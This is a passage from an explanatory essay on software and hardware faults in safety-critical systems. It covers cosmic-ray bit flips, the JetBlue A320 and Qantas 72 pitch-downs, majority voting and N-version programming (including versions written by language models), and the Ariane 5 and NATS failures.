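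Daniels and Tudor are reasonably worried about companies lobbying regulators to accept software developed to no safety standard if it has a long enough service history. Under the testing rule, such a history is much weaker evidence than it seems. Hours of service count only if they come from the same version of the software on the same hardware, the new use matches the old one, and somebody recorded every failure.

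### Why a rate does not excuse a defect

An engineer who has read the lift's code knows that it will move with a load of 2,600 kg. For her, the chance of failure at that load is one. A hospital manager who knows only how often porters bring heavy loads would estimate one failure in 20,000 trips. Both can be right, because the manager's figure reflects his uncertainty about the next load. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability on these grounds. If the approach shows that we have little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, they call this "a benefit, not a defect".

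A low failure rate may only mean that the dangerous input is rare. It does not show that a defect was unavoidable, since the engineer could have predicted the failure at 2,600 kg before delivery.

A regulator can use a failure rate and still reject software with a known defect. Littlewood and Wright calculated that a reactor protection system with one failure in 6,636 demands would meet the one in 1,000 requirement at 99% confidence. They still assumed that no regulator would license the system until someone had removed the defect that caused the failure.

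## Hardware faults that corrupt correct software

The lift's undersized variable was a programming mistake, but a hardware fault could cause the same failure in a correct program. If the programmer had used a 16-bit variable, which can hold values up to 65,535, and made no other mistakes, a load of 2,600 kg would be stored as 260 and the program would keep the motor off. In binary, 260 is 256 + 4. If a stray particle changed the bit worth 256 from 1 to 0 just before the program checked the load, the memory would hold 4 and the lift would start.

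This is the kind of malfunction that most deserves to be called an unavoidable glitch. The chip is sound and the program is correct, so no review or proof of the program would have found a mistake. When an engineer loads the lift with 2,600 kg the next morning, it does not move.

Most flips would do no harm, though. Of the 16 bits in that variable, only the one worth 256 would make the program accept this load if it flipped. Flipping any other bit leaves the number above 200.

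### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly protons, that reach Earth from outside the solar system. They collide with air high in the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. A neutron has no electric charge, so it passes easily through an aircraft's skin and a computer's case. Occasionally one hits the nucleus of an atom in a chip, and the fragments leave a trail of electric charge. A memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as a small charge or voltage, and a strong enough trail will flip the stored value. The cell still works and holds the right value again as soon as the program writes to it.

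The air absorbs most of these neutrons before they reach the ground. JESD89, a test standard for computer chips, uses a reference value of 13 energetic neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level in New York. IEC 62396, which covers aircraft electronics, uses 6,000 at 40,000 feet, about 460 times as many.

Eruptions on the Sun can raise the rate further for a few hours. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre for solar research, balloon-borne sensors detected nearly ten times the normal dose rate at about 40,000 feet during a solar storm in November 2025, the highest level at that altitude in almost 20 years. Radiation experts estimated that errors in aircraft memory could reach around 60 per hour per gigabyte at the peak.

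If errors rise in step with radiation, the ordinary rate at cruising altitude would be about 6 per hour per gigabyte. A flight computer with one megabyte of such memory would then have a flip roughly every 170 hours, and 6,000 aircraft in the air at once would have 36 an hour. Chips differ widely in sensitivity, so this estimate could be far off. Even if it is a hundred times too high, those aircraft would still have about nine flips a day. Airliners lurch far less often than that, so nearly all flips must be harmless or corrected.

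Designers could make flips rarer with radiation-hardened chips, which many spacecraft use. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners do without these chips because the chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. Airliners rely mainly on spare channels, along with error-correcting memory and protective software. Daniels, who co-wrote the paper on the misuse of statistics and helped write DO-178C, once worked on the landing gear software for the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of critical data and counted how often it found one corrupted. He suspects that flips are common at cruising altitude and would like to know what those counters show.

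### Processors that calculate wrongly

A processor can also leave the factory with a flaw that makes it calculate wrongly. For example, one circuit may be slightly too slow, so it gives a wrong answer only for certain numbers or at certain temperatures. The chip can pass its maker's tests and then give wrong answers for years without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because it only corrects data that changes after it is stored, and these answers are already wrong by then.

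Engineers at Meta and Google drew wide attention to the problem in 2021. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, traced missing files to one core of one processor. Meta's system calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and skipped any file whose size was zero. The core calculated 1.1^52 correctly, but when it calculated 1.1^53 and dropped the fraction, it got 0 instead of 156.

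In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core made an error when encrypting data and the exact reverse error when decrypting it. Text encrypted on that core decrypted correctly there but came out as gibberish on any other, so a program that checked its work by decrypting on the same core would have found nothing wrong.

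For *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang and colleagues studied more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 gave wrong answers. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma and colleagues trained language models on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for such faults. Most of the individual errors were small, but the models trained on faulty machines still ended up with different internal values from those trained on healthy ones, and in some runs the training error suddenly jumped. These figures all come from data centres and may not hold for the chips in aircraft or cars.

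On the flawed core, the fault can look like a repeatable software defect, but it disappears when the same program runs on another core. A developer who tries to reproduce it on a different machine will probably fail and may blame a glitch. Replacing the chip fixes the problem, so for the software team the flaw is much like a worn part. The chip's maker could catch more of these flaws by testing for longer, but as with any repeated check, each additional round would tend to find fewer.

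### The JetBlue A320

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The nose of the Airbus A320 suddenly dropped without any command from the pilots, and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the other 102 people on board were unhurt. The crew diverted to Tampa without further trouble. These details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records.

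On an A320, two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) respond to the pilots or the autopilot by moving the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down and roll the aircraft. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, attributed the pitch-down to the second ELAC and said the autopilot had stayed on. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

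Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus warned airlines about a version of the ELAC software called L104. In the worst case, according to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), the computer could move the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day requiring airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. An airline could fly an affected aircraft up to three more times without passengers to reach a repair base.

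Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that the recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a software change, but their sources said that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft in the United States might need the work, at three hours of labour each. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still grounded, according to SIDC. A later directive, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), still bars L104 but lets airlines install approved later versions as well as L103+.

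### What is known about the cause

Airbus cautiously blamed radiation. Its alert describes a vulnerability in one type of ELAC running L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares". In a public statement the same day, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" critical to the flight controls. Airbus did not state outright in either document that a particle hit the computer on Flight 1230.

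SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a bit flip. This conclusion could be wrong if the real cause was not on Airbus's initial list. There may never be direct proof, because a bit flip leaves no trace, as in the Toyota case.

The regulators have said less. The FAA directive calls an ELAC malfunction "a possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. EASA was still using similar wording in July 2026. The NTSB reported that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design", again as a possible factor. The NTSB has examined both ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other parts of the aircraft to their makers for testing. Its published record lists the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause.

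Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, checked satellite data for a solar event that day and found the Sun abnormally quiet. The newsletter, which admits it has no specialist expertise, speculates that an engineer told a manager a solar flare could have caused the fault, and that this remark became the official explanation. The lack of solar activity is a good reason to doubt the "intense solar radiation" explanation, but it does little to rule out a bit flip, since cosmic rays also arrive on quiet days. SIDC also found no burst of solar protons that day, and considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.

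The newsletter also points out that no aircraft is known to have pitched down during the November storm, when L104 was still in service. That is very weak evidence against radiation as the cause. Suppose the fleet normally had one such event a year, and the storm raised the rate tenfold for 12 hours. Those hours would carry the same risk as five ordinary days, so the chance of an event during the storm would be only about 1.4%.

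It is less clear how new software could make a computer more vulnerable to particles. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2025) could at first think of only one clear way, which was to remove protective code present in an earlier version. Daniels (2025) suggested in the same discussion that the new version may have added a function without protecting the data it relied on. In his 2026 article, he guessed that the other channels did not cross-check the new function and that the software lacked safeguards such as triple copies of critical data.

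His guess fits what Airbus has published about the purpose of L104. The alert links that version to a programme of extra safety features described in Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). One of them limits how far the nose can rise after the aircraft has lost its normal protections, to delay a stall. The brochure does not name L104, so we can only infer that the version included this feature. But FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* also says the update was designed to protect against loss of control. If so, a change meant to make the aircraft safer introduced the weakness.

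Daniels also argues that flips must be fairly common, because one upset an aircraft so soon after the software's release. The timing is less striking than he suggests, because Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) already listed L104 as a new option that February, some 20 months before the event. He is probably right that flips are common, but the estimate from memory size is a better reason to think so.

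It is also unclear who wrote the vulnerable code. Hepher reported that Thales told Reuters the function is "supported by software that is not under Thales' responsibility", but did not say whose responsibility it was. In the exchange with Daniels, Ladkin wrote that people were astonished because the design had worked until somebody developed it further.

### Qantas Flight 72

An earlier Airbus accident began with a hardware fault that investigators understood much better. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three units supplying air and motion data to the flight control computers. One began to send false spikes in the angle of attack. The software on the 737 MAX also acted on false values of this measurement.

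Unlike MCAS, the A330's software compared readings from more than one sensor and was designed to ignore spikes. When it detected a spike, it used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live readings. This worked for single spikes and most groups of spikes. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the software treated it as a valid reading. The computers then responded as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down.

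In its final report (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau attributed the accident to the failing unit combined with this software limitation. The bureau could not establish why the unit failed. It knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the limitation had caused a pitch-down. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that similar spikes should no longer cause a pitch-down, even if another unit fails in the same way.

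If Airbus is right about the cause, the JetBlue event required a software weakness as well as radiation. Airbus states that only L104 has the vulnerability, although particles strike an ELAC just as often when it runs L103+. The airlines dealt with the vulnerability by changing the software. SIDC treats the JetBlue event as fundamentally different from the Qantas accident, because it attributes the JetBlue event to external radiation and the Qantas accident to internal hardware and software problems. That distinction is fair as a description of what triggered the two events.

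Designers can't stop particles from hitting chips, but they could influence whether a wrong bit moved the elevators. Whether they should have known better depends on what was wrong with L104. Aviation authorities had published guidance on particle strikes years earlier, and Daniels cites a 2011 industry document that recommends keeping three copies of critical values. If the new function lacked such protection, its developers fell short of accepted practice. They are less to blame if they did protect it and the bit flip got through a gap that nobody had thought of.

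The Qantas flaw was harder to find by testing, because a tester would have had to send two spikes almost exactly 1.2 seconds apart. A reviewer could have found it more easily by asking what happens if the reading is still wrong when the software starts to trust it again.

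## Detecting and outvoting errors: checks, copies and separate versions

While it runs, a safety-critical system needs to detect the errors that its designers could not prevent. A computer can check whether stored data has changed, whether a program is still running and whether a result makes sense. It can also compare its results with another computer's. Most of the simpler checks work well against random hardware faults but catch very few design defects.

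### Checks on stored data

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit that the memory stores with each value to make the total number of 1s even. The number 260 is 100000100 in binary, which has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If a particle flips the bit worth 256, only one 1 remains, and the hardware detects the error when the program next reads the value. Parity doesn't show which bit changed, and it misses two flips in the same value because they make the count even again.

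An error-correcting code uses several parity bits, each checking a different selection of the data. If a bit flips, only the checks that cover it fail, and the combination of failed checks identifies its position. Five checks can pass or fail in 32 combinations, which is enough to identify any of 21 bits (the 16 in the corrected lift program's variable plus the five parity bits) or to show that nothing is wrong. The hardware then flips the bad bit back. However, Daniels notes that error-correcting memory does not protect values while they are inside the processor.

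A program can also keep three copies of its most important values, as the Airbus A380's landing gear software did. EASA required the developers to protect the software against bit flips, even though the system already had spare channels. They identified the critical data and stored one of the three copies of each value with every bit inverted. When one copy disagreed, the software restored it from the others. The inverted copy presumably helps against a fault that affects all three in the same way. If a fault set all three copies to zeros, ordinary copies would agree on 0, but an inverted 16-bit copy would decode to 65,535.

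None of this helps if the value is already wrong when the program stores it. In the original lift program, with its eight-bit variable, a load of 2,600 kg would put a 4 in all three copies, each with the correct parity. A checksum, which does for a whole block of memory roughly what parity does for one value, has the same limit. It would not have caught the mistyped constant in the Milstar launch, because the constant hadn't changed since the engineer typed it.

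### Checks on running programs

A watchdog timer is a counter that restarts the computer unless the program resets it in time. It catches a program that has stopped or is stuck in a loop, whether the cause is a flipped bit or a coding mistake. It doesn't catch a program that produces wrong answers but still resets the timer in time, and it can miss a task that has stopped if another task keeps resetting the timer.

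Two processors can run the same program and compare outputs. A difference reveals a random hardware fault, but not which processor has it. Comparison also catches many processors that calculate wrongly because of a flaw, provided the two chips don't share it. It can't reveal a defect in the program itself.

A plausibility check rejects values that can't be right, such as a negative weight. It works whether a particle, a broken sensor or a programmer's mistake caused the bad value, but only if the value is implausible. Suppose a porter always rides in the lift, so the program rejects any reading below 50 kg. The check would stop the lift at a load of 2,600 kg, which the faulty program records as 40 kg. But the program would record 3,000 kg as 440 kg, which is plausible, and start the motor.

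An acceptance test checks a finished result using a different method from the one that produced it. For example, a program that calculates a square root can multiply the answer by itself and compare the product with the original number. Such tests are most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

A check can catch a design defect only if it uses information that the faulty code lacks. Suppose the lift's programmer adds a test that reads the sensor again and compares the two readings. If the new reading also goes into an eight-bit variable, both variables hold 4 and the test passes. If it goes into a 16-bit variable, the program compares 4 with 260 and keeps the motor off. The mechanical switch under the floor is a better check because it responds to the weight without using the program's numbers.

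### What a majority vote gains

With three computers, a system can go on working with the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each computer fails with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two computers fail or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each of three computers has an independent probability p = 0.001 of being wrong, a majority vote fails about three times in a million, or about 333 times less often than one computer. The gain shrinks as p rises and disappears at p = 0.5. Above that, voting makes a wrong result more likely. Three computers that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 64.8% of the time.

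Even rare common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels, take away much of the benefit. Suppose p is still 0.001 but one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three computers, such as overheating. The vote now fails about 13 times in a million instead of three, and ten of those failures come from the shared cause. (The voter can also fail, and that adds to the total directly.)

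Copies of a program share its design defects, so a failure caused by such a defect occurs in every copy. If one copy fails with probability p because of the defect, three copies also fail together with probability p.

### Separately written versions

Engineers have tried to get round this with design diversity, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. Running several such versions side by side and having them vote is called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that already used pairs of separately written programs. One controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and disconnected itself if the two programs' outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could then land safely using backup procedures. The other controlled railway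 signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and turned them red if the outputs differed.

Supporters hoped that voting would also save money, because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. The approach depended on separately written programs failing independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of the same program. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers had already removed ambiguities from the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before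 the researchers ran it on a million more. They counted a test as a failure if any of the program's 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

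About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by using the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both of the students' universities, so where the students studied doesn't explain the overlap.

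Voting still helped, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that the average version failed about 700 times in a million and the average group of three about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. The versions' individual failure counts imply that, with independent failures, a group of three would have failed about once in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

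### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that it showed only what happens when a class writes small programs without a rigorous process and with too little testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was also far lower than the 0.27 in one of the critics' experiments, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

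The critics also cited a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that developers removed from six versions before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since a voter compares outputs and two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. The Los Angeles team had published no failure rates and had not tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 versions did test for independence and led to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's.

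One objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. A voter that receives three different answers can at least detect that something is wrong. That is enough for a railway signal, which can turn red, but not for an aircraft, which needs a working flight control system until it lands.

Knight and Leveson won the argument about independence, mainly because their critics had not measured it. The critics still had reason to believe that a better process would reduce shared failures. According to Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, later work by Cai and others showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce such failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for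 their program, which is less than people often suppose. They did not conclude that separate versions were useless, though they said N-version programming would not be their first choice.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why isolating the programmers isn't enough. An input's difficulty, d, is the share of all the programs different people might write that would fail on it. A program picked at random fails on that input with probability d, and two programs picked separately both fail with probability d².

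The overall chance that both fail is the average of d² across the inputs the system meets in use. By the definition of variance,

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they were developed separately.

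Suppose a tenth of inputs each have a 0.1 probability of making a program fail, and the rest never do. The average program fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times higher. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance in failure probability across inputs.

Three such programs with a majority vote would fail with probability 0.1 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.0028. That is 3.6 times better than one program, but if the programs failed independently, it would be about 34 times better. If the difficulty is concentrated in fewer inputs, voting can make failure more likely. Suppose one input in 60 causes 60% of programs to fail and the other inputs cause no failures. A single program still fails with probability 0.01, but a vote among three fails with probability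 0.648 / 60 = 0.0108.

The result assumes that all the programs come from the same pool of programmers and methods. As Almeida and colleagues explain, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, the two programs may fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The gain then comes from giving the teams different methods, not just from keeping them apart. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B goes further than a second program could, because it uses no software.

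### Three versions or one good one

Even a modest gain might justify the cost of extra versions. Les Hatton estimated in 1997 that three voted versions would be five to nine times more reliable than one typical state-of-the-art version. Daniels and Tudor quote the estimate but caution that it comes only from Knight and Leveson's data. His estimate is presumably lower than the 19-fold improvement because he compared three ordinary programs with a single better one.

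Hatton also argued that voting becomes more valuable as the required reliability rises. To test this, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7 after four removals and reached 92 after fifteen, but by then very few failures remained to measure. In the NASA data, which covered six simulated conditions, the gain ranged from about 2 to 64. It was smallest in the condition where individual programs were most reliable, the opposite of what Hatton expected. A developer therefore can't simply apply his factor to a new project.

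Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001, according to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). Sha asked how a team should spend a fixed amount of time and money, and almost always preferred one reliable version to three that vote on the result. The answer depends on how quickly extra work improves a single program. Further checking of one program removes fewer and fewer defects, which supports Hatton's conclusion. But Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Both approaches may therefore leave the same defects in place.

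Regulators disagree too. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA promotes separately developed software. It has said it won't accept a careful development process as the only protection for flight controls against a shared fault that disables everything. EASA says it requires independence, but not necessarily separate versions. The FAA held a different view, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to agree on a common position. Daniels and Tudor trace EASA's policy to a draft that the agency never formally issued, which relied on a position paper that has since been withdrawn.

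Support for using separate versions is weak, but EASA still has a reasonable case for them. Testing can't show that one program meets the billion-hour target, so it makes sense to want a backup. The harder problem is that separate teams usually work from the same requirements. Two versions of the 737 MAX's software would both have pushed the nose down, because the requirements specified it. A simpler backup that used different sensors would protect against more faults than a second version of the same program would.

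### Versions written by language models

Cost was one of the main objections to writing a program several times, but language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used the same specification and again required each program to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million cases. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

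More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Geometry was again the main problem. The specification required programs to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would contain them. The 21 programs that failed form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those pairs, the two programs came from different agents.

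Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the technique is useful. Much of the improvement is due to one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, not much more than the voted groups' 131. Voting protected well against choosing the worst program but did little about the mistake that many of the others shared.

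Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

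The best pair of models in that study reached 97%, but the best model alone reached 98%, so a team with one clearly superior model may do better without a vote. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes won't necessarily be independent. In their results, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

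Almeida and colleagues paired programs written by 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before such models became common. A pair failed only if both programs were wrong. On one problem, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, pairing a person's program with a model's reduced failures 407-fold. Pairing two human programs reduced them 212-fold, and pairing two model programs reduced them 119-fold. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed less often than they would have if their programs had failed independently, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows.

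These figures come from three small arithmetic problems, and the failure rates are so low that a few faulty programs can change them greatly. Counting a pair as correct when either program is right also suits only some systems. It works for a reactor if either program can order a shutdown, but when two flight control programs disagree, there is no way to tell from the disagreement which one to follow. People who now write code with a model's help will presumably make mistakes more like the model's.

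Cheap extra versions may be more useful before delivery than in service. When two programs disagree during testing, at least one is wrong or the specification is unclear, and an engineer has time to find out which. Ron and colleagues traced some of their failures to a specification that allowed two ways of comparing angles, which gave different answers in borderline cases. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the programs are correct, since programs with the same mistake also agree.

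## What the software does after it detects an error

A check that detects an error seldom reveals its cause. Suppose somebody wheels a scanner into the lift, and the program rejects a reading of 40 kg as too low. If a particle flipped a bit in memory, the program only needs to read the sensor again. If the sensor is worn out, the next reading may be just as wrong, so the program needs a second sensor. If the variable is too small to hold the weight, neither another reading nor a second sensor will help. The designer has to choose the response in advance, so they have to guess which cause is most likely.

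The lift can get by without a good guess, because it can refuse to move. A rocket in flight can't.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One was active and the other was on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed.

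Part of each unit's software aligned its sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch staff had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The alignment software therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

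The alignment function calculated a number that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded this limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The developers had known that seven variables might overflow. They protected four but left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

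Ariane's software detected its error, whereas the lift's program, which has a similar problem with an undersized variable, stores a wrong number and carries on. Ariane's software raised an exception, which is a signal that an operation could not finish normally. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later, when the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air broke the rocket apart.

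Shutting down a unit is sensible when its hardware breaks, because the other unit probably still works, but it is a terrible response to a design fault that both units share. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the rocket's development. The developers had considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board preferred the view that "software should be assumed to be faulty" until it is shown to be correct using the best accepted methods.

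Both units were in good working order when they shut down. If the exception had stopped only the alignment function, the rest of the software would presumably have kept supplying good data. The board recommended confining exceptions, where possible, to the task that raised them, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

### Le Lann's dissent

The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software, but Gérard Le Lann argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the real faults lay in system engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into a complete specification for each part. The range of the number that overflowed depended on how fast the rocket flew, which no programmer could have been expected to work out. If engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the board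 would presumably have blamed a hardware design error.

Le Lann also found that the designers had assumed, without writing it down, that at most one unit would fail and that a failed unit would go silent. Both units failed, and the second sent misleading data before going silent. He thought identical units were acceptable only if the designers had proved that the system contained no design faults. Otherwise the units had to differ, so that one fault would be less likely to disable both.

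In a later article, Le Lann added that the code everyone was inspecting belonged to an "Ariane 4.5" that nobody had ever meant to build, a rocket with Ariane 5's technology that needed alignment after lift-off. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a web page from a research group at Bielefeld University, calls his argument compelling.

Le Lann is right that a programmer who followed the specification could not have known the number's range. But the board had also criticised the missing trajectory data, so the two accounts differ mainly over which profession was responsible. Le Lann also gives too little weight to how the software responded to the error. A missing requirement caused the overflow, but the rocket could probably have survived it if the unit had not shut down.

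### Retrying and restarting

The simplest response is to try the same operation again. Suppose an elusive defect makes a program fail once in 1,000 runs, and a second attempt is independent of the first. Both attempts fail with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose the input that triggers a repeatable defect arrives once in 1,000 runs. Every retry uses the same input and fails too, so the program still fails once in 1,000 runs. If the program has both defects, retrying reduces its failures only from about two in 1,000 runs to about one.

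Retries also suit bit flips and brief interruptions in communication. They help less if the conditions that caused the first failure persist. If the elusive defect also causes one retry in ten to fail, both attempts fail in one run in 10,000. The retries in Gray's Tandem logs nearly always worked, but they ran in a separate process that did not inherit all the conditions of the first.

A retry can be dangerous if the first attempt has already had a physical effect. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler effectively retried the treatment when she pressed the key to proceed after "Malfunction 54", and the patient received a second overdose.

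Restarting the whole program clears its memory, so it can fix problems that a retry can't, such as a corrupted variable or two tasks waiting for each other. But restarting takes time and discards information that the program may need. Ariane's units could not usefully restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown was too difficult.

A restart is also useless if the input that caused the failure is still waiting to be processed. This happened on 28 August 2023 to the flight plan processing system at NATS, which runs air traffic control over most of the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, the software searched for a suitable waypoint (a named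 point on the route) and chose one with the code DVL. The software was looking for Deauville in France, but the DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave the UK before entering it.

The software raised an exception and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data would reach the controllers. The backup, which ran the same software, took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both were out of action within 20 seconds. Engineers restarted the system repeatedly, but the plan was still at the front of the queue, so the system received it again each time it reconnected. They broke the cycle only after contacting the manufacturer, more than four hours into the failure. By then staff were entering plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

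The manufacturer had received a requirement to handle duplicate waypoints but missed it during coding. Both companies told the review panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures, the same assumption that had led to the loss of Ariane 5 twenty-seven years earlier. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the main system.

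Planned restarts suit software aging, such as the memory leak in the lift's program, but how often they are needed depends on how much people use the lift. If the hospital grows and the lift makes 1,200 trips a day instead of 400, the memory will run out after about 27 days instead of 80, and a monthly restart will come too late. By then everyone may have forgotten why the restarts were scheduled, because the restarts have hidden the leak.

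### Going back to a saved state

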